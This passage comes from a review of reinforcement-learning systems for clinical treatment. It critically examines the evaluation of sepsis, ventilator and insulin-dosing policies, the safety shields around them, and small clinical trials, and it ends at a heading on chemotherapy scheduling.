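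The training data came from 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital. Komorowski and colleagues trained 500 models on different samples of 80% of the data, and chose the one whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence bound on the remaining 20%. They then tested this model, the AI Clinician, on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals. Using weighted importance sampling, they estimated its value at 84.5 points, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. The AI Clinician would have given vasopressors 30% of the time, while doctors gave them 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to its recommendations.

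The estimate of 84.5 seems too high. The calculation discounts rewards by 1% per step, and the average training record has about 14 steps, so a typical survivor earns about 87 points. An average of 84.5 would therefore mean that nearly everybody survived, whereas 16.4% of these patients died in hospital. Better doses of two treatments are unlikely to prevent almost every death from sepsis. The estimate probably depends heavily on which patients' treatment matched the policy. The low mortality among patients with matching doses has the same weakness, because doctors and the system may agree mainly on patients who are easy to treat.

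As a safeguard, Komorowski and colleagues restricted the policy to actions that doctors took fairly often and excluded transitions (combinations of state, action and next state) seen fewer than five times. If the rule removed individual transitions, deaths that followed a particular dose in only four cases would disappear from the model, and the dose would look safer than it was.

In a 2019 critique, Jeter, Josef and colleagues reported that under the same kind of evaluation, a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors. They also objected that the system recommended vasopressors for patients with normal blood pressure, and that nearly two-thirds of the patients never received vasopressors and so had no need for the system.

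In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that weighted importance sampling evaluates a no-drug policy using only the patients who received no drug, who are the healthiest. They argued that their own policy could not benefit from this because it recommends more vasopressors than doctors gave. But in explaining this, they conceded that the method can credit a policy for good outcomes that occurred because the patients were less sick. The patients whose treatment matched a policy with more vasopressors could still be healthier than the average patient given the same doses.

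Komorowski and colleagues' other replies vary in strength. They fairly objected that the critics' illustration of the danger shows little about the AI Clinician, because it used one patient and a different model, trained on 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. They answered the complaint about unnecessary vasopressors by saying that the critics treated doctors' decisions as the gold standard, although practice varies widely and nobody knows the best time to start the drugs. They accepted that the first model might have learned some incorrect decisions.

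They also published two checks. In simulations that followed the doctors' policy, the model predicted a mortality of 22.47%, compared with the actual 22.5%. This supports the model's accuracy under the doctors' policy, but the AI Clinician recommends different treatments. The other check showed that doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237, they chose it at most 5% of the time, and even at 5%, only 1 patient in 8,000 would receive three recommended treatments in a row.

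Komorowski and colleagues described the system as a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready as a medical device", and called for prospective testing, meaning tests on new patients.

### Adding safety penalties to the AI Clinician

Festor and colleagues, including several of the original developers, later defined four decisions they considered obviously dangerous and counted how often doctors had made them. Central venous pressure, measured in a large vein near the heart, roughly indicates how much fluid a patient has.

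| Decision | Times the situation arose | Doctors made this decision |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid at very low blood pressure | 29,089 | 54% |
| Maximum vasopressor at high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid at very low blood pressure and low central venous pressure | 661 | 54% |
| Maximum fluid at normal blood pressure, with signs of fluid overload | 9,409 | 37% |

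The original AI Clinician recommended the four unsafe decisions less often than doctors had made them, though the difference was not significant for the third. Festor and colleagues then retrained it with a penalty of 30 points for each unsafe decision. They chose the size of the penalty by trial and error. Doctors had made an unsafe decision at 2.2% of recorded steps, and the retrained policy recommended one at 1.9%, a relative reduction of 12%.

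That still left 18,929 unsafe recommendations. The designers had already defined what they wanted to forbid, so a filter could read the patient's actual blood pressure and block the two overdoses. Underdosing is harder to prevent because the filter would have to require treatment. Doctors left low blood pressure untreated more often in patients with less organ failure and lower levels of lactate, which rises when circulation is poor. Festor and colleagues suggest that doctors may have tolerated the low pressure because these patients were otherwise relatively well.

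In off-policy evaluation, the retrained policy scored 90 points, the original policy 99.5 and the doctors 0. Festor and colleagues conclude that making the policy safer reduced its performance only slightly. These scores are hard to accept as they stand. If the reward still ranged from −100 to 100, a score near 0 would mean that about half of the doctors' patients died, but 90-day mortality in the original Boston data was 18.9%.

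### When to start vasopressin

Later work on sepsis addressed a narrower question. Doctors treat septic shock, in which blood pressure falls dangerously, with a vasopressor called norepinephrine, and may add a second one, vasopressin. Nobody knows the best time to add it. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy that decides each hour whether to start vasopressin. Because the policy chooses between only two actions, the records cover each one far better than they would if there were 25.

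The rule for starting vasopressin was trained on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and tested on 628 others from the same hospitals and 10,217 from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States. In the outside hospitals, doctors started vasopressin in 31% of patients. The learned rule would have started it in 87%, usually earlier and when the norepinephrine dose was about half as high (a median of 0.20 instead of 0.37 µg/kg/min).

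The rule scored 31 points higher than the doctors under weighted importance sampling (95% interval 15 to 52). Among the 628 California patients, the interval ran from −48 to 129, which is compatible with the rule being much worse than the doctors. Kalimouttou and colleagues also compared deaths according to whether each hour's treatment agreed with the rule, adjusting for recorded differences between patients. The odds of death were lower when treatment agreed with the rule (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91). If 40% of patients would otherwise die, this odds ratio corresponds to a death rate of about 35%.

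They took confounding seriously. One check used an outcome that the rule could not affect, whether death fell in an odd or an even hour, and found no significant association. Another calculated an *E-value*, the strength a hidden factor would need to explain the whole result. For a risk ratio R above 1, it is

E = R + √(R(R − 1))

For a common outcome such as death in septic shock, analysts approximate the risk ratio by the square root of the odds ratio. That gives 0.9, or 1.11 when inverted, so E is 1.46. A hidden factor could account for the finding if it were linked to both agreement with the rule and survival by a risk ratio of 1.46. The upper end of the interval, 0.91, gives an E of only 1.27, so a weaker factor could remove the finding's statistical significance. The records did not include the source of infection or how soon doctors brought it under control, and either could plausibly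 matter that much.

The result also depended on choices in the analysis. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 moved the odds ratio to 0.91, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.11. The association was no longer significant with either two-hour steps or equal weights for the parts of the reward.

Randomised trials give a further reason for doubt. *ABC's of AI*, a guide for clinicians that uses OVISS as its example, cites a relative risk of death of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04) for drugs of this type and advises caution about the larger benefit in OVISS. It adds that timing and patient selection may explain part of the difference, as some earlier studies suggest. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, intensive care physician Natalie Achamallah commented that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions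 better than clinicians do. Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge that confounding may have obscured the true effects, and say that randomised trials are needed before bedside use.

### Ventilator settings

A mechanical ventilator keeps patients breathing but can injure their lungs if it applies too much pressure or volume. The policy has to choose several settings at once. With six settings at five levels each, there are 15,625 combinations, most of which doctors will never have used.

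*Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025) restricts the permitted combinations of settings and *factors* the action, which usually means estimating each setting's contribution separately and adding them up. In this example, the network would need 30 outputs instead of 15,625. This reduction relies on the settings having roughly separate effects, but pressure and volume in the lungs are closely related.

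The same work identified a danger in dividing settings into levels. Suppose one level covers pressures from 5 to 9, and doctors nearly always choose 5 or 8. If the policy picks that level and the software sets the midpoint, the patient gets a pressure of 7, which the records hardly cover, even though the policy appears to follow common practice. The researchers compared ways of converting levels back into settings and adapted two offline algorithms to handle continuous and discrete settings together.

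They worked with clinicians on the reward, which counts days free of the ventilator and time within safe ranges. In their evaluation, all three of their algorithms improved on the doctors' policy, though each balanced safety and performance differently. *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also rewards gentle ventilation, and adds verification on a digital twin, a simulation meant to behave like the patient. The twin can be used to try settings that doctors did not use, but the results are only as reliable as its simulation of the lungs.

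### Insulin after heart surgery

Blood glucose often rises after heart surgery, even in people without diabetes. GLUCOSE, a reinforcement learning model, recommends insulin for the first 24 hours after surgery, using over 70 measurements an hour. Desman and colleagues trained it on 5,228 patients from the Boston database, tested it on another 920, and validated it on 649 from a database covering many hospitals. About 7.6% of the Boston patients had at least one episode of low blood glucose.

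The method combines conservative Q-learning with a network that estimates the whole distribution of future rewards, so that averaging does not hide rare bad outcomes. But training discourages low glucose only through the reward, without a separate limit. The reward is 0.2 when glucose is between 140 and 180 mg/dL and falls to its minimum of −1 at 70 and at 220. A glucose of 40 mg/dL, which is an emergency, therefore receives the same penalty as one of 220.

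FQE gave these average returns:

| Patients | GLUCOSE | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 920 test patients | 0.0 (−0.07 to 0.06) | −1.29 (−1.37 to −1.20) |
| 649 patients from other hospitals | −0.63 (−0.74 to −0.52) | −1.02 (−1.16 to −0.89) |

The result from the outside database is the better guide, because Desman and colleagues trained 200 models and kept the one with the highest lower confidence bound on the 920 test patients, which favours models that happened to do well on those patients. In the outside database, the advantage over doctors was about a third as large. Unclear medication records forced them to exclude 4,838 patients from that database, and they kept only 649. To check whether the exclusions mattered, they ran GLUCOSE on the excluded patients, and it recommended similar doses, to within half a unit on average. This shows that its behaviour was consistent, but without accurate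 insulin records they could not estimate whether the doses would have worked.

Importance sampling would have been impractical here. The doctors' hourly dose equalled GLUCOSE's recommendation 27.3% of the time in the test set. If agreement were independent from hour to hour, about one patient in 34 trillion would match for a full day. Full matches would be more common than this because agreement is correlated across hours, since a stable patient may need no insulin for hours, but they would still be scarce and mostly easy cases.

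Desman and colleagues also reported that patients spent the most time in range when the doctors' doses agreed with GLUCOSE's. But the researchers measured agreement by adding up the differences over the day, so 3 units more than GLUCOSE recommended in the morning cancel 3 units fewer at night. The AI Clinician's developers had warned about the same flaw in their own dose comparison.

The most quoted result is that GLUCOSE's hourly doses were off by an average of 0.90 units in the test set, compared with 1.97 for the treating doctors. In the outside group, the errors were 1.90 and 2.24. These errors were measured against the average recommendation of two endocrinologists for ten patients in each group. The endocrinologists worked from the complete record, including the insulin each patient actually received and the glucose levels that followed. The figures therefore measure agreement with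 expert hindsight rather than patient outcomes, since no patient received GLUCOSE's doses. An average error also counts 2 units too many the same as 2 too few, though too much insulin is the more immediate danger.

Desman and colleagues point out that the arrangement put GLUCOSE at a disadvantage, because it had only the information available at each hour. In a further round, they gave six other clinicians the complete records as well. The senior intensive care doctors came slightly closer to the endocrinologists than GLUCOSE did, and the junior doctors and nurse practitioners were slightly further away, but none of the differences was significant. Two more senior doctors then rated all the dosing plans without knowing whose they were, and judged GLUCOSE as good as the human plans or better for safety, effectiveness and acceptability. However, these ratings are weak evidence about low blood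 sugar, the most important harm, because at the usual rate only one or two of the 20 patients would have had it.

### Tests on clinicians and new patients

Some researchers have tested the advice on clinicians rather than on records. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used 24 patient scenarios to examine how the AI Clinician's suggestions affect prescribing. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) address a similar question in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. Such experiments can show whether doctors follow bad advice, but they can't measure the effect of good advice on patient survival.

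The results above for the AI Clinician, OVISS and GLUCOSE are all retrospective. Desman and colleagues want to run GLUCOSE without showing anyone its recommendations, then test it in a clinical trial. The OVISS researchers plan to use their model in real clinical settings, according to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*. The 2025 ventilation project announced a prospective study in hospitals in Germany, Spain and Poland, due to begin that year. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, describes most of the evidence on AI-guided fluid treatment as still retrospective.

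One randomised trial compares earlier and later use of vasopressin, which is close to the question studied in OVISS. According to the *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial, 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternate between two recommendations: add vasopressin when the other vasopressors reach the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine, or wait until they reach 0.4. The main outcome is death within 28 days. Fewer deaths at the lower threshold would support starting earlier, as OVISS recommends, but would not show that a learned rule that tailors the starting point to each patient works better than a simple fixed threshold.

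## Insulin dosing in simulated and actual patients

Type 1 diabetes has a simulator that regulators accept, whereas sepsis has none good enough to train a policy on. Researchers can train an insulin dosing policy on one virtual patient, test it on others and try out shields without hurting anybody, but moving on to real patients is much harder.

### Why insulin is hard to dose

Insulin injected under the skin acts slowly. *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management* (Taku, Gupta and Singhal, 2026) puts the peak effect of rapid-acting insulin at 90 to 120 minutes after the dose. The glucose sensor also lags because it measures glucose in the fluid under the skin, not in the blood. A controller that evaluates a dose using only the next few readings will therefore treat the dose as ineffective.

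The controller may then give more insulin, and the doses add up, which clinicians call *insulin stacking*. Suppose each unit eventually lowers a patient's glucose by 30 mg/dL. At 250 mg/dL, a dose of 3 units would lower it to 160. An hour later the reading is still 240, so the controller gives another 3 units. Together the two doses eventually lower glucose to 70, the threshold for low blood glucose, and a third would cause an emergency.

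Patients also differ greatly. The virtual patients in one common simulator weigh between 24 and 111 kg, and they vary in how strongly they respond to insulin and how fast they absorb food. A controller has to infer these traits from changes in glucose, which also depend on exercise, illness and the time of day.

Withholding insulin isn't a safe default either, because a person with type 1 diabetes who gets none will develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

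### The UVA/Padova simulator

Researchers at the universities of Virginia and Padova built a simulator from differential equations for digestion, glucose and insulin. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts it as a substitute for animal tests of insulin controllers. Simglucose, a free version in Python, has 30 virtual patients: ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults.

The equations for insulin under the skin show where the delay comes from. For *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng built a simulator of the same family that uses two compartments:

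dA/dt = u − (k₁ + k₂) A

dB/dt = k₂ A − k₃ B

A is the insulin in the first compartment, B is the insulin that has moved to the second, and u is the delivery rate. Insulin enters the blood at the rate k₁A + k₃B, so a dose given all at once arrives gradually. Similar equations describe how food moves through the stomach and intestine.

All the virtual patients are simulated with the same equations and differ only in constants such as k₁. A policy that works on all 30 has been tested on 30 sets of constants, but not on a fever or a blocked tube. Kwon and colleagues made the test harder by adding exercise, daily rhythms, sensor noise and dosing errors. They also extended the model to type 2 diabetes, in which patients still make some insulin but respond to it poorly.

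### The low-glucose suspend rule

Insulin pumps had a simple shield before anyone used learned policies to control them. With *low-glucose suspend*, the pump stops delivering insulin when the sensor reading falls to a preset threshold. The rule works whatever the pump's usual program does, and its only assumption about the patient is that more insulin is unsafe below the threshold.

In 2013, Richard Bergenstal and colleagues published a randomised trial of this rule in 247 people with type 1 diabetes who had a history of lows at night. Everyone used a pump and a glucose sensor for three months, and half the pumps could suspend insulin for up to two hours. People with those pumps had about a third fewer lows at night. HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over recent months, changed about equally in both groups, so the pauses did not noticeably worsen overall control. All four people who had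 a severe low were in the group without the rule.

However, the rule acts late, when earlier doses may already be enough to cause low blood glucose. Some later pumps therefore suspend insulin delivery when they predict low blood glucose.

### Training on one patient and testing on nine

Kwon and colleagues tested whether a policy trained under a cost limit stays safe on patients it was not trained on. They used eight algorithms. Four of them (CPO, PCPO, FOCOPS and PPO with a Lagrange multiplier) appeared in the section on training. Three others are closely related to these: TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier; RCPO, which penalises the reward; and CUP, which projects each update back towards the limit. The eighth, CRPO, alternates between raising reward and lowering cost.

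Every five minutes, the policy recommends a mealtime or correction dose (a *bolus*) and an amount of food, while the background insulin stays fixed. Its 14 inputs include the insulin still active from earlier boluses and the time and size of the next scheduled meal. Real controllers rarely receive such reliable information about upcoming meals.

Kwon and colleagues trained nine policies with each algorithm, one for each combination of three age groups and three treatments (type 1 with a pump, type 2 with a pump, and type 2 without one). They trained each policy on a single virtual patient for 5 million steps, or about 47 simulated years. They then tested it on the other nine patients in the same age group for seven simulated days, and repeated everything with three random seeds.

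In their comparison, seven of the eight algorithms kept glucose in range 83 to 89% of the time on the training patients, but only 74 to 78% of the time on unseen patients. The individual losses ran from 8.4 to 12.7 percentage points. The eighth algorithm, PCPO, managed only 37% on the training patients and 39% on the unseen ones, so it had never learned the task. Both sets of figures come from seven-day runs, so the longer test did not cause the drop.

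Kwon and colleagues interpret the drop as a failure of safety guarantees to transfer, but the cost limit was already loose. By their formula, a steady glucose of 60 mg/dL incurs a cost of about 0.53 per step, and the limit was 100. If the limit applied to each one-day training episode, as it normally does in the OmniSafe library they used, a patient's glucose could stay at 60 mg/dL for almost 16 hours a day without exceeding it. The reward discouraged this, but a policy could still satisfy the constraint and be clinically unsafe.

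Training on one patient probably also widened the gap. Training with a single insulin sensitivity doesn't teach a policy to act cautiously when glucose responds unexpectedly. Kwon and colleagues chose this design because data on individual patients is scarce, but a developer with access to the simulator could train on many virtual patients, and should. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap would remain with such training.

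Some of the gap may arise because the training patients are easier to treat, rather than because the policies generalise poorly. Zhao, Chaw and colleagues (2025), in *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning*, trained a separate policy for each of Simglucose's 30 patients and tested it on the same patient. The first patient in each age group, the one Kwon and colleagues trained on, averaged 92.1% of time in range, while the other 27 averaged 85.7%. Those first patients therefore seem easier to treat. The two studies' simulators differ too much to subtract this 6.4-point difference from the gap Kwon and colleagues found, but a fair test of generalisation would also train policies on the harder patients and test them on the easier ones.

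### Fixed rules against forecasts

Kwon and colleagues then put two shields around the trained policies. The first follows fixed rules:

- Below 70 mg/dL, it orders 15 g of carbohydrate and blocks boluses.
- Above 250 mg/dL, it orders a correction bolus, unless 2 or more units are still active.
- Below 100 mg/dL and falling, it blocks boluses.

They describe this shield as a mimic of low-glucose suspend, but the pump feature stops the background insulin, whereas the shield lets it continue. The pump feature also never gives extra insulin or food. The results are therefore evidence about this particular set of rules and do not contradict the trial in real patients.

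The second shield forecasts glucose about two hours ahead. Several neural networks each predict a possible course, and the forecast is a weighted sum of their predictions. For a new patient, the networks stay as they are and only the weights w change, to fit that patient's recent data:

minimise ‖Gw − y‖² + λ‖w‖²

G contains the networks' predictions for past periods, y contains the changes in glucose that followed, and λ keeps the weights small. The shield then works as follows:

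1. Below 60 mg/dL, favour 15 g of carbohydrate and penalise every bolus.
2. Between 70 and 180 mg/dL, penalise all but the two lowest bolus settings.
3. At 80 mg/dL or above, take the boluses the policy rates most highly, combine each with every meal size, and forecast the result. Penalise any combination whose forecast drops below 80 or rises above a limit somewhat under 180.
4. Choose an action using the adjusted probabilities.

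The next table shows how each shield affected the results of two of the algorithms on unseen patients with type 1 diabetes. The figures come from the appendix tables that break down results by shield. The risk index, where lower is better, is the average of the glucose risk score that Fox and colleagues used.

| Policy | Shield | Time in range | Low events | High events | Risk index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
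| CPO | None | 81.7% | 12.4% | 0.3% | 4.8 |
| CPO | Fixed rules | 82.7% | 1.8% | 7.1% | 6.0 |
| CPO | Forecasts | 86.9% | 5.5% | 0.2% | 3.2 |
| PPO with a multiplier | None | 78.7% | 13.3% | 2.0% | 5.5 |
| PPO with a multiplier | Fixed rules | 73.2% | 3.5% | 14.2% | 9.4 |
| PPO with a multiplier | Forecasts | 85.8% | 4.0% | 2.4% | 3.9 |

The event rates cannot simply be shares of time, because with time in range they add up to less than 100%, but they are still useful for comparing the rows. The fixed rules removed most of the lows but caused many more highs. Kwon and colleagues describe a cycle in which a forced correction overshoots, the resulting low triggers a forced meal, and glucose climbs again. The simulator may make this worse because it does not enforce its one-hour gap between meals during a low, so the rule can trigger carbohydrate several times in a row.

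The forecasting shield did better overall, but CPO had three times as many lows with it as with the fixed rules, so someone most worried about lows might still choose the rules. Kwon and colleagues state that forecasting consistently reduced both lows and highs, but their figures for PPO show highs rising from 2.0 to 2.4%.

The main results tables, one for each type of treatment, give the change in time in range from adding the forecasting shield, in percentage points:

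| Algorithm | Type 1 | Type 2 with a pump | Type 2 without a pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| PPO with a multiplier | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
| RCPO | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 |
| CRPO | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 |
| FOCOPS | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 |
| CUP | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
| PCPO | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |
| Average | +4.5 | +7.8 | +4.4 |

The gains of 13 to 14% for CPO and PPO in the paper's abstract apply only to type 2 diabetes with a pump. For type 1, the average gain in the text is 6.08 points, but the eight values in the table average 4.5. The average in the text seems to leave out the two algorithms that did not gain, since the other six average about 6.1.

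PCPO hardly improved because the shield only adjusts the probabilities the policy assigns to doses. If the policy rarely selects a sensible dose, making bad doses less likely doesn't help much. In the type 2 group without a pump, glucose also became more variable with three algorithms, which Kwon and colleagues attribute to the rescue meals.

A further experiment by Kwon and colleagues suggests smaller gains. They ran the shield with patients who followed 100, 75 or 50% of the recommendations. CPO gained 3.5, 4.2 and 3.6 points respectively, so the shield did not depend on full compliance. But in the main experiment, which also had full compliance, CPO's three gains averaged 7.8 points, compared with 3.5 here. PPO gained 5.6 points instead of 8.9. For these runs, they reported results for whichever penalty size gave the highest time in range, which favours the shield.

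### What the shield's theorem covers

The forecasting shield comes with a safety theorem. Suppose that for any action, the forecast is unlikely to be too high by more than ε at any point in the window:

P( max (forecast − actual glucose) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − α

If the shield permits only actions whose lowest forecast is at least 70 + ε mg/dL, glucose stays at or above 70 mg/dL throughout the window with probability at least 1 − α. This follows because actual glucose is at least the forecast minus ε with that probability. The threshold of 80 mg/dL corresponds to an ε of 10 mg/dL.

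The experiments do not establish α. Kwon and colleagues justify the 10 mg/dL margin as about twice the forecaster's typical error of 4.4 mg/dL, but that figure is the root mean square error over all steps, while the theorem concerns the worst error in a two-hour window. The forecaster's results on unseen patients are more worrying. Even after its weights had adapted to each patient, which reduced the error by only 1 to 10%, the average absolute error ranged from 8 mg/dL for adults with type 2 diabetes to 30 mg/dL for children with type 1. It exceeded the margin in five of the nine groups, including all three with type 1.

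The condition must also hold for each action in each state, not just on average over all forecasts. This is because the shield selects actions with reassuring forecasts, and a disproportionate share of those forecasts will be too high.

The theorem covers a single two-hour window, so it does not cover low blood glucose that begins later or bound the combined risk of a day's 288 decisions. Later doses can also change the outcome of an action that passed its check.

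A more serious problem is that the shield in the experiments, unlike the one in the theorem, makes risky actions less likely instead of forbidding them. It subtracts 5, 10 or 15 from the logarithm of their probability and then rescales, which divides their odds by about 150, 22,000 or 3.3 million. If the policy gives a risky dose with 99% probability and a safe one with 1%, the smallest penalty lowers the probability of the risky dose to 40%, and the middle one lowers it to 0.4%. Kwon and colleagues chose the penalty for each algorithm by its performance, so some policies may have run with the smallest.

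Penalties also cancel out if every action receives the same one. By the paper's definition, an action fails if its forecast is above the upper limit at any time in the window, including the start. Once glucose is above that limit, every action on the shortlist fails and gets the same penalty. The forecasts then no longer distinguish a sensible correction dose from one that would cause low glucose, just when the policy is most likely to give a large bolus. Boluses outside the shortlist get no forecast and no penalty, so they become relatively more likely.

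The shield turns off forecasting when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL. Kwon and colleagues found that small amounts of noise in this range made the shield overreact with repeated rescue meals, so they left the decision to the policy. The cap on bolus size still applies from 70 to 80. Below 70, the simulator blocks any bolus, with or without a shield, so even the "unshielded" policies had some protection that a real pump would have to supply.

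The evidence for the shield is therefore the simulation results, which are encouraging for competent policies. But the forecaster learned from the same family of equations it then had to predict, and Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that an unannounced meal or acute stress could invalidate its forecasts. The shield also made a run 30 to 40 times slower, which should matter less because the controller acts only every five minutes.

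### Other controllers with safety limiters

Zhao and colleagues built a controller for type 1 diabetes that needs no meal announcements. Its policy reads only the last hour of glucose values, and a separate safety module multiplies each dose by

(glucose / 112.5) × (glucose / previous glucose)²

The ideal blood glucose level here is 112.5 mg/dL. The module stops insulin when glucose is below 80 mg/dL and reduces doses at night, by 20% after 8 p.m. and by 40% before 3 a.m.

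Across the 30 virtual patients, the median time in range was 87.5% and the median time below 70 mg/dL was 0.75%. No patient's glucose fell below 50 mg/dL in ten simulated days. These results are better than those of Kwon and colleagues' shielded policies for type 1 diabetes, but each patient had a personal policy. Training each policy took more than 4,000 simulated days. Zhao and colleagues note that this would take over a decade with a real patient, with frequent failures during training.

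The safety module is an unusual limiter because it can raise a dose. When glucose rises from 150 to 160 mg/dL between readings, it multiplies the policy's dose by 1.6. Neither the policy nor the module accounts for insulin that is still active, so the formula doesn't prevent doses from stacking. The largest dose in the tests was only 0.52 units, which kept the danger small. Zhao and colleagues measured how much their changes to the learning algorithm contributed, but these tests don't isolate the effect of the safety module.

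Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* that a correction based on the current reading comes too late to prevent low blood glucose. Their system learns a glucose forecaster from data the policy generates during training. It simulates several sequences of doses, rules out any that would take glucose below 54 mg/dL, and chooses the remaining sequence with the highest predicted reward. If none remain, a separate safety controller takes over.

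In the UVA/Padova simulator, this kept adults in range 72.5% of the time, 2.54% more than the baseline, without increasing severe lows or highs. That is a modest result for a safety limiter, which is mainly meant to reduce severe events. The threshold may be part of the reason. It has no margin for error, so if a forecast is 10 mg/dL too high, the limiter can allow a dose that takes the patient to 44 mg/dL. It also allows doses that are forecast to take the patient to between 54 and 70 mg/dL, which is still low.

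Comparing time in range across papers is risky because it depends heavily on what the virtual patients eat. Zhao and colleagues gave adults 290 to 400 g of carbohydrate a day, following Chinese guidelines. They note that a rival controller with 89.6% time in range had been tested on ten adults who ate only 180 g.

Taku and colleagues worked from recordings of 12 real people with type 1 diabetes and relied on penalties in the reward. They report a mean glucose of 80 mg/dL with 64% of values in range, and conclude that their model reduces the risk of both lows and highs. If the two figures describe the same values, that conclusion can't be right. A time in range of 64% looks only mediocre on its own, but it doesn't show how many of the other values were low. For the mean to be 80, at least 16% of all values must have been below 70 mg/dL, whereas clinicians usually aim for less than 4%. The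 values were also predictions, since the people in the recordings had received their usual doses.

### A trial in hospital patients

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, tested a learned policy with patients. Their system, RL-DITR, recommends insulin injections for inpatients with type 2 diabetes. It learned from the records of 12,981 inpatients. The researchers divided each patient's day into seven periods around meals and bedtime.

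Wang and colleagues first trained a *patient model* to predict how glucose would respond to each dose, then used it as a simulator for training the policy. On patients held out from training, its predictions for the next day were off by an average of 38 mg/dL. A policy trained only to do well in the simulator could learn to exploit such errors, so training also rewarded agreement with the doctors' doses. This is a soft limit, like those in the previous section that keep an offline policy close to the records. There was no separate cost. The reward was −1 for every reading below 70 mg/dL, so a reading of 65 received the same penalty as one of 35.

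On 40 past cases, RL-DITR's doses differed from an expert panel's by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors and 0.95 for senior ones. As with GLUCOSE, this measures agreement with experts, not patient outcomes. Endocrinologists then reviewed RL-DITR's plans at the bedside and used those they accepted.

The trial took place in one Shanghai hospital in 2022. Sixteen patients received doses recommended by RL-DITR for up to five days. A physician reviewed the recommendations twice a day and rejected about one in ten. The hospital provided standard meals, scheduled no exercise and kept other diabetes drugs unchanged. The trial excluded people with ketoacidosis or planned surgery.

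| Measure | First 24 hours | Last 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Mean glucose | 11.1 mmol/L (200 mg/dL) | 8.6 mmol/L (155 mg/dL) |
| Time in range | 61.4% | 85.5% |
| Time below range | 1.2% | 1.3% |

Average glucose fell substantially and lows did not become more common. But the trial had no control group, and patients admitted to hospital to get their glucose under control usually improve. When Wang and colleagues calculated how many patients they needed, they used earlier research and data from the hospital's previous patients to estimate that glucose would start at 11 mmol/L and fall by 2.5 after clinicians adjusted the insulin. It fell by exactly 2.5, as they would have expected from ordinary care, so the result gives no sign that RL-DITR did better than doctors. It may have saved doctors time, and those who used it rated it highly for that.

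No patient had severe hypoglycemia, which the trial defined as glucose below 40 mg/dL or an episode that required help. With only 16 patients, the 95% upper bound on the risk is 17%. The doctors could refuse recommendations, which also acted as a shield, so the result reflects the safety of the policy and the doctors together. The results don't show what would have happened if the tenth of the recommendations that the doctors rejected had gone ahead.

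Wang and colleagues call for a large randomised trial at several hospitals. It would have to be much bigger than the first trial to show an advantage over clinicians. If patients' average glucose varies with a standard deviation of 2.4 mmol/L, as it did on the last day of the first trial, the new one would need about 480 patients in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.5 mmol/L over ordinary care. Detecting a difference in severe lows would take far more patients, because severe lows are rare.

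### What marketed systems use

A closed-loop system connects a glucose sensor to an insulin pump through a control program, which adjusts the dose without the patient's intervention. Zhao and colleagues and Huang and colleagues report that the FDA-approved systems on the market use two older methods. The first, PID control, calculates the dose from the error in glucose, using the same three terms that Stooke and colleagues applied to the Lagrange multiplier. Medtronic's 670G, the first approved closed-loop system, uses this method. The second, model predictive control, forecasts glucose with a model of the patient, calculates the best series of doses, gives the first one, and recalculates with the next reading.

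According to Huang and colleagues, PID control tends to give too much insulin after meals, and model predictive control performs poorly when its model is inaccurate. Most of these systems are *hybrid*, meaning that the user still has to enter the carbohydrate in each meal, and people often estimate it badly. Learned controllers are attractive mainly because they could remove the need to enter carbohydrates.

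The older methods have much better evidence in people. In 2019, Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues published a six-month randomised trial of a closed-loop pump in 168 people with type 1 diabetes. Time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71% among those who used the closed-loop pump and stayed at 59% for those with a sensor and an ordinary pump.

In Simglucose, Zhao and colleagues' learned controller beat PID control by 11 percentage points, even though the PID controller was given the carbohydrate content of each meal. But Zhao and colleagues wrote the PID controller themselves rather than using the program from a marketed pump. The learned policies had also trained for a simulated decade on each of the 30 virtual patients, while the PID controller had not.

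## Scheduling treatment under toxicity and capacity limits

Chemotherapy doses are usually weeks apart, so a whole course may involve only six or eight decisions, and a scan may not show whether one dose worked until after the next. An insulin pump, by comparison, makes 288 decisions a day, and the effect of each appears within hours. Harm from cancer treatment also accumulates, because some drugs and radiation cause damage that never fully heals. Patients may also need the same nurses or machines, so treating one can mean delaying another.

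### Counting the dose

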